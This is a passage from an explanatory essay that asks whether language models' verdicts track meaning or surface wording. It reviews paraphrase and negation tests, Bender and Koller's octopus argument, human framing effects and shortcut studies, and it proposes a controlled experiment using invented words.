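Even training on only harmless edits can have this effect. In the invented example below, such training halves the model's response to any changed word. Here, z is the log-odds that the log is consistent.

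| Version of the log | Right verdict | z before training | z after training on harmless edits only | z after training on both kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "closed", "open" | Inconsistent | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| "shut", "open" | Inconsistent | **+0.2** | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| "closed", "later open" | Consistent | +0.4 | **−0.1** | +1.0 |

Bold marks the wrong verdicts. Before training, the model is oversensitive to "shut". After training on harmless edits, it handles "shut" correctly but no longer responds enough to "later". It gets two of the three versions right both before and after training, but a test of only harmless rewordings would show a clear improvement. Nothing in the training discouraged the new error, because the two versions in each training pair always had the same answer.

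The last column shows that a model can avoid both errors. It has to respond less to "shut" and more to "later", so the training has to include examples of each. The trade-off is unavoidable only if developers define a "harmless" edit by the number of changed words. Developers can instead define it by meaning, but then they have to decide which edits keep the right answer, and it is hard to check that two texts mean the same thing.

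Word suppression carries a similar risk. Jiang and colleagues' program mostly suppressed connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations, and its instructions tell the model that common function words are almost always filler. That assumption is reasonable for a simple maths problem, but in the tests of negation, changing "until" to "once" or adding "not" was enough to change the answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try more neutral instructions. Their benchmarks also measure accuracy on separate questions rather than matched pairs, so the gains don't show whether the program would suppress the word "later".

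## Do these failures show that models follow surface form rather than meaning?

A model that changes its answer because of a doubled space, and keeps it when a new word reverses the meaning, seems to react to the words themselves and not to what they mean. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A system whose verdicts follow meaning gives equal verdicts to texts with equal meaning, and changes its verdict when the meaning calls for it.
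2. Language models fail on both counts more often than chance explains.
3. So the verdicts of language models do not follow meaning.
4. So they follow surface form.

Several researchers have defended parts of this view. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave logically inconsistent answers, and doubted that better prompts or larger models would fully solve the problem. Schröder and colleagues used their reworded moral scenarios to argue that language models do not simulate human psychology. But the best-known argument for the view doesn't depend on wording failures.

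### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. On this account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent it is used to convey. A model that only learns to predict text is trained on many expressions but no intents, so in their view no amount of text can teach it meaning.

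They illustrate this with two people, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can congratulate her, because B used to reply that way to similar messages. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

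Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-2 was a small model from 2019, so we can infer little from its output about the models of 2026.

They accept that BERT, a language model from 2018, had probably learned something about meaning, because patterns in text partly reflect meaning. They also exempt systems trained on more than form, for example on photos linked to text, datasets that label one sentence as entailing another, or unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. Developers now train many chatbots on captioned images, human ratings of answers and the results of running code, so the exemption probably covers most current models to some degree. It is unclear how much such training teaches them about meaning.

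The tests in earlier sections also measure something slightly different from what Bender and Koller call "meaning". Whether a log is consistent depends on its logical content, and a simple logic program can work out that "closed at 09:00" and "not closed at 09:00" conflict without any information about what a valve is. By Bender and Koller's definition, the program understands neither sentence, yet it would never change its judgement when it shouldn't. So their conclusion could be true of a model that passed every wording test, and a model that failed the tests wouldn't prove them right.

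### People who understand both wordings

The argument's first premise implies that someone who understands two texts with the same meaning will judge them alike. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives a counterexample. People were asked to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths, and the two groups tended to choose differently.

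| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: **72%** chose this | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: **28%** |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: **22%** | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: **78%** |

If 600 people are at risk, saving 200 means that 400 die, so the two rows describe the same programmes. Yet the share of people choosing the sure option fell by 50 percentage points. If the two groups were alike, at least half of their members would have picked the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, who presumably understood what both wordings meant.

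One way to save the premise is to deny that the two wordings mean the same thing. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two descriptions must be information equivalent as well as logically equivalent. This means that a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used.

*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an older study in which people gave a research team a larger budget if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. It also describes a later study in which Sher and McKenzie gave participants background on either a very impressive or a very unimpressive team and asked them to describe its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to give the number of successes when the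 team was impressive. A manager who reads about 30 successes therefore learns something about the writer's opinion of the team, and it makes sense to take that into account. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar explanation for why people prefer beef that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat". The first phrase may suggest that beef is usually less lean than this.

This explanation works well for the research team and the beef, but not obviously for the disease. Both disease programmes are framed the same way, so for the explanation to work, describing them in terms of lives saved would have to hint that the sure option is better than the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that it does.

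The framing effect in the disease problem might have other explanations. In 1995 Kühberger found that the effect disappeared when the description of the sure option was complete, stating both that 200 people will be saved and that 400 will not. Perhaps some people had read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If they also read "400 people will die" as "at least 400", the two sure options have different truth conditions, so they differ in more than wording. McKenzie and colleagues aren't convinced, because similar effects occur with bets for money, where "at least" is an implausible reading.

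The disease problem may not have a right answer. A person's values may not settle whether saving 200 people for certain is better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. If so, choosing differently under the two wordings is not an error, because neither choice was worse than the other.

This defence doesn't extend to school maths, where each problem has one right answer. A model that switches from that answer to a wrong one after a paraphrase that doesn't change the problem has made a mistake. The human evidence therefore weakens the first premise most for preferences, ratings and moral judgements, and least for consistency checks and exam questions. But people got about one in five of the plain edited riddles wrong, so understanding doesn't guarantee the right answer even when a question has a clear one.

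Sher and McKenzie's point also affects how to interpret some results about language models, because models learn from text by people who choose their words for a reason. A model that rates the team with "30 successes" more highly may have picked up the same hint that a human manager would. It would then be responding to what the speaker means, but a test that only checks logical equivalence would still count the change as a flip. A doubled space carries no such hint, so this explanation cannot account for flips caused by one.

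### Having an ability and using it

The third step of the argument could mean that models sometimes don't base their verdicts on meaning, or that they can't. One wrong verdict doesn't show that a model can't, just as adding up a restaurant bill wrongly doesn't show that a person can't add.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found a gap of this kind. They asked ten open models, with about 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare two things, as in "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" They also asked for each river's length in separate prompts. Other questions covered mountains, stadiums and chilli peppers. The models would have got more comparisons right if they had relied on the numbers they gave in the separate prompts.

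To see what else affected the choice, the researchers built a balanced set of questions in which four factors varied independently. For each factor, they divided the model's accuracy when the factor was present by its accuracy when it was absent. A ratio of 1 means the factor made no difference.

| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The larger item comes first in the question | Almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, the strongest surface cue in every model |
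| The larger item is the more famous one | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| The larger item's name is associated with words like "longest" | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers rank the two correctly | About 1.5 for the largest models |

The researchers report the size of the order effect regardless of which position the model favoured. Swapping two rivers in a question doesn't change its meaning, so the order effect is oversensitivity. The last row shows an effect of content. The same models' verdicts depended on both order and content.

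How much the models relied on surface cues rather than their own numbers varied with size. For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula that used only the surface cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. The numbers were more predictive for larger models. The largest models also relied on their numbers more when the numbers were accurate, but models with 7 to 8 billion parameters didn't. Asking for written reasoning made models of every size use their numbers more consistently.

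A model may be able to give a river's length when asked but not have it available while comparing rivers. That would explain why writing out the steps helps, since the length is then part of the text. On either reading, the model's failure isn't caused by a lack of factual knowledge.

A defender could use the distinction between ability and use to dismiss any failure as a slip, so the distinction needs separate evidence that the ability exists. Lehmann and colleagues' numbers provide such evidence. There was also a little for GPT-3.5, which preferred "popcorn" when the prompt was about what Sam loves eating and "chocolate" when it was about what she believes. Without such evidence, repeated failure is a good reason to doubt the ability. Whether the model could have done better also makes no difference to someone who relies on one verdict about one contract.

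### Failures that survive controls

Failures that chance can't explain are enough to support the second premise, though preferably they would be in current models. Some findings in earlier sections meet this standard better than others.

| Finding | Main control | Newest models in the test | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy swings with the prompt template | A judge reads the answer | Models from 2025 | Little change in averages, some flips |
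| Treatment advice changes with the patient's gender | A matched paraphrase | Llama 3.1 | No good evidence of a special effect |
| Answers change after a harmless paraphrase | Screened paraphrases, no random sampling | GPT-4.1, Qwen 3 | A clear effect |
| Answers change after random letters | 20 answers per prompt, with noise subtracted | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | A clear effect, smallest in GPT-5.5 |
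| Moral ratings stay after a change of meaning | Human ratings, but no paraphrase baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 | A clear failure in GPT-4o-mini |
| The famous answer returns after a riddle is edited | Human answers | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Between 14% and 65% wrong |
| The answer stays after somebody adds "not" | Questions about invented people | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 | Many failures, some on odd questions |

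So the second premise is true for both kinds of failure, but an effect can occur "more often than chance explains" and still be small. Random letters moved GPT-5.5's accuracy on an individual question by only 2.4 percentage points on average. That shows that its verdicts sometimes depend on something other than meaning, but it is far from showing that they don't depend on meaning at all.

Jang and Lukasiewicz's doubts about larger models have held up insofar as these errors persist in 2026. Their tests differ too much from the newer ones to show how much the models have improved.

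### Verdicts that depend on both

The CondaQA results from 2022 show that a model's verdict can depend on both meaning and surface form, whereas the last step of the argument assumes that it depends on only one. When UnifiedQA-v2-3B had answered correctly on the original passage, it changed its answer for 9% of the scope edits that kept the right answer, and switched to the new right answer for 63% of those that changed it. A model that reacted only to the amount of changed text would have about the same rate in both groups. The two groups of edits were not matched for size, which may explain part of the 54-point gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The model still failed to switch to the new right answer for 37% of the edits that changed it.

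"Surface form" also needs a definition before anyone can test the claim. A model's only input is text, so all its judgements, including the correct ones, depend on form in a trivial sense. The claim becomes informative when someone names a rule, such as "if the two sentences share most of their words, answer that one entails the other", and predicts which errors it will cause.

Bender and Koller cite a case where this worked. In 2019, McCoy and others suspected that BERT relied on shared words in this way and built a test set where the rule gives the wrong answer. BERT scored significantly below chance. Guessing would have produced a score near chance, so the lower score is good evidence that BERT followed the rule. Lehmann and colleagues' formula for the smallest models is similar evidence.

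The flips caused by random letters, however, were uncorrelated between models. They show that verdicts are fragile, but not that the models share a simple surface rule.

Memory is one of two other sources of error that don't fit the choice between form and meaning very well. When familiar wording triggers the answer to an old riddle, the model comes closest to following surface form, as the argument claims. But some errors on Malek and colleagues' disguised puzzles may come from recognising the underlying problem, which is a matter of content.

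The other is a wrong inference about what the asker wants, as when a reasoning model changed the rabbits from "permanently" to "temporarily" infertile. A rule about surface form doesn't easily explain why the model treated this particular word as an error. In Bender and Koller's terms, the model seems to have misjudged the speaker's intent. Its verdict counts as undersensitive, but the cause may have been that it gave the presumed intent too much weight relative to the literal words.

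### Steady verdicts don't prove understanding

Conversely, consistent answers across paraphrases aren't enough to show that a model represents meaning to any degree, since a program that gives every question the same answer is also perfectly consistent. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) argues only that if models can competently reconstruct a meaning in various forms, this indicates some level of semantic representation.

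It is harder for a model to also change its verdict when it should. Even so, the older models that scored almost perfectly on NMoNLI had trained on examples from the same narrow set. Most models in the study of Moore's paradox ranked the sentences as people do, but apparently often by recalling the rule that sincere assertion implies belief.

Invented words make recall harder. Anyone who knows English can tell that "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug" contradict each other without knowing what "blicket" or "wug" means, because the contradiction depends only on "all", "some" and "don't".

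Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, used such sentences to test four small neural networks, not large language models. They trained the networks from scratch on an artificial language in which words like "all", "some" and "not" always had the same meaning. The networks had to name the logical relation between two sentences. The last two columns of the table show results for pairs like the one about blickets, in which both sentences have the same invented noun and verb and exactly one sentence must be true.

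| Network | New sentences, known words (% right) | Contradictory pairs, invented words (% right) | The same pairs after nine times as much training (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 96.0 | 90.7 | 85.5 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 95.1 | 55.7 | 84.2 |
| Convolutional | 95.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| Self-attentive | 93.1 | 23.7 | 80.0 |

An ordinary test with known words would have made all four networks look almost equally competent. Their scores on the contradictory pairs also varied a lot from one set of invented words to another, even though the logic was the same.

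Goodwin and colleagues used two more tests that would work with any model. In the first, they took sentence pairs that a network had labelled correctly and swapped one function word, for example "all" for "some". They kept only swaps that changed the right label, so a network that ignored the swap was always wrong. In the second, they reversed the order of the two sentences, since two sentences that contradict each other do so in either order. After the smaller amount of training, the networks recognised only 57% to 67% of the reversed versions of contradictory pairs they had labelled correctly.

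Anyone testing a large language model this way should invent new words. Psychologists and linguists have long used "blicket" and "wug", so both words probably appear in the model's training data, along with discussions of the experiments. Even with new words, the pattern "All X Y, some X don't Y" is familiar from logic textbooks, and a model could have memorised it.

It is debatable whether that would be a failure. Logicians also judge this pair by its pattern, because the pattern alone makes the sentences contradictory. A model that reliably applied the pattern to any noun and verb would have grasped the logical content of "all", "some" and "don't" well enough to answer this question. Bender and Koller would still say that it hadn't learned meaning, because nothing in the test connects the words to the world.

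### A decisive experiment

An experiment to test whether models follow form or logical content would need to edit the same texts in two ways, one that keeps the right answer and one that changes it. The log below has two statements that give the same time. One edit expresses the second time differently, and the other replaces it with a different time.

| Second time | Familiar words | Invented words | Right verdict |
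|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | At 09:00 the valve was closed. At 09:00 the valve was not closed. | At 09:00 the prell was dask. At 09:00 the prell was not dask. | Inconsistent |
| 9 a.m. | At 09:00 the valve was closed. At 9 a.m. the valve was not closed. | At 09:00 the prell was dask. At 9 a.m. the prell was not dask. | Inconsistent |
| 10:00 | At 09:00 the valve was closed. At 10:00 the valve was not closed. | At 09:00 the prell was dask. At 10:00 the prell was not dask. | Consistent |

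Let p be the share of "consistent" verdicts when a model judges the same text many times. The effect of wording is then W = p(9 a.m.) − p(09:00), and the effect of meaning is M = p(10:00) − p(09:00). Different ways of reaching a verdict predict different results:

| What the verdict follows | W | M |
|---|---|---|
| Logical content | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the two times look different | 1 | 1 |
| Whether one sentence has an added "not" | 0 | 0 |

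Testing only the harmless edit would not distinguish the first row from the last, because W is 0 in both, and testing only the change of meaning would not distinguish the first row from the second. The experiment would also show where a model falls between these cases if its verdicts depend on both form and content.

The edit to "9 a.m." also serves as the paraphrase baseline, because it changes the same part of the text by a similar amount. Twenty answers per prompt, as in the tests with random letters, would give a reasonable estimate of p. The researchers would still have to subtract the remaining noise before averaging the absolute value of W. With 400 different texts, a flip rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

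Researchers would need to write new texts and keep them off the internet until the test is over. Current models would probably get nearly all two-line logs right, so a test made up only of those couldn't separate the explanations. The test would also need long documents and less common ways of resolving a conflict, along with the two controls suggested for the riddles: new questions that only resemble a famous problem, and a note that odd wording is deliberate.

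People should judge the same texts, partly to check the answer key and partly because the human flip rate isn't zero. Each person should see only one version of each text, as a model does when every prompt starts a new conversation, because people who see both can notice that they are equivalent and adjust their answers. When McKenzie and colleagues showed the same people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, only about 20% switched, far fewer than the half or more that Tversky and Kahneman's separate groups imply. That gap may also reflect other differences between the two samples, and McKenzie and colleagues counted only participants who had passed a comprehension question.

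Even a perfect score wouldn't rebut Bender and Koller's claim, because the word "prell" refers to nothing outside the text. Testing the claim would require questions about things in the world that the model can be right or wrong about. One of their own examples pairs a photo of some dogs with the question of how many are jumping.
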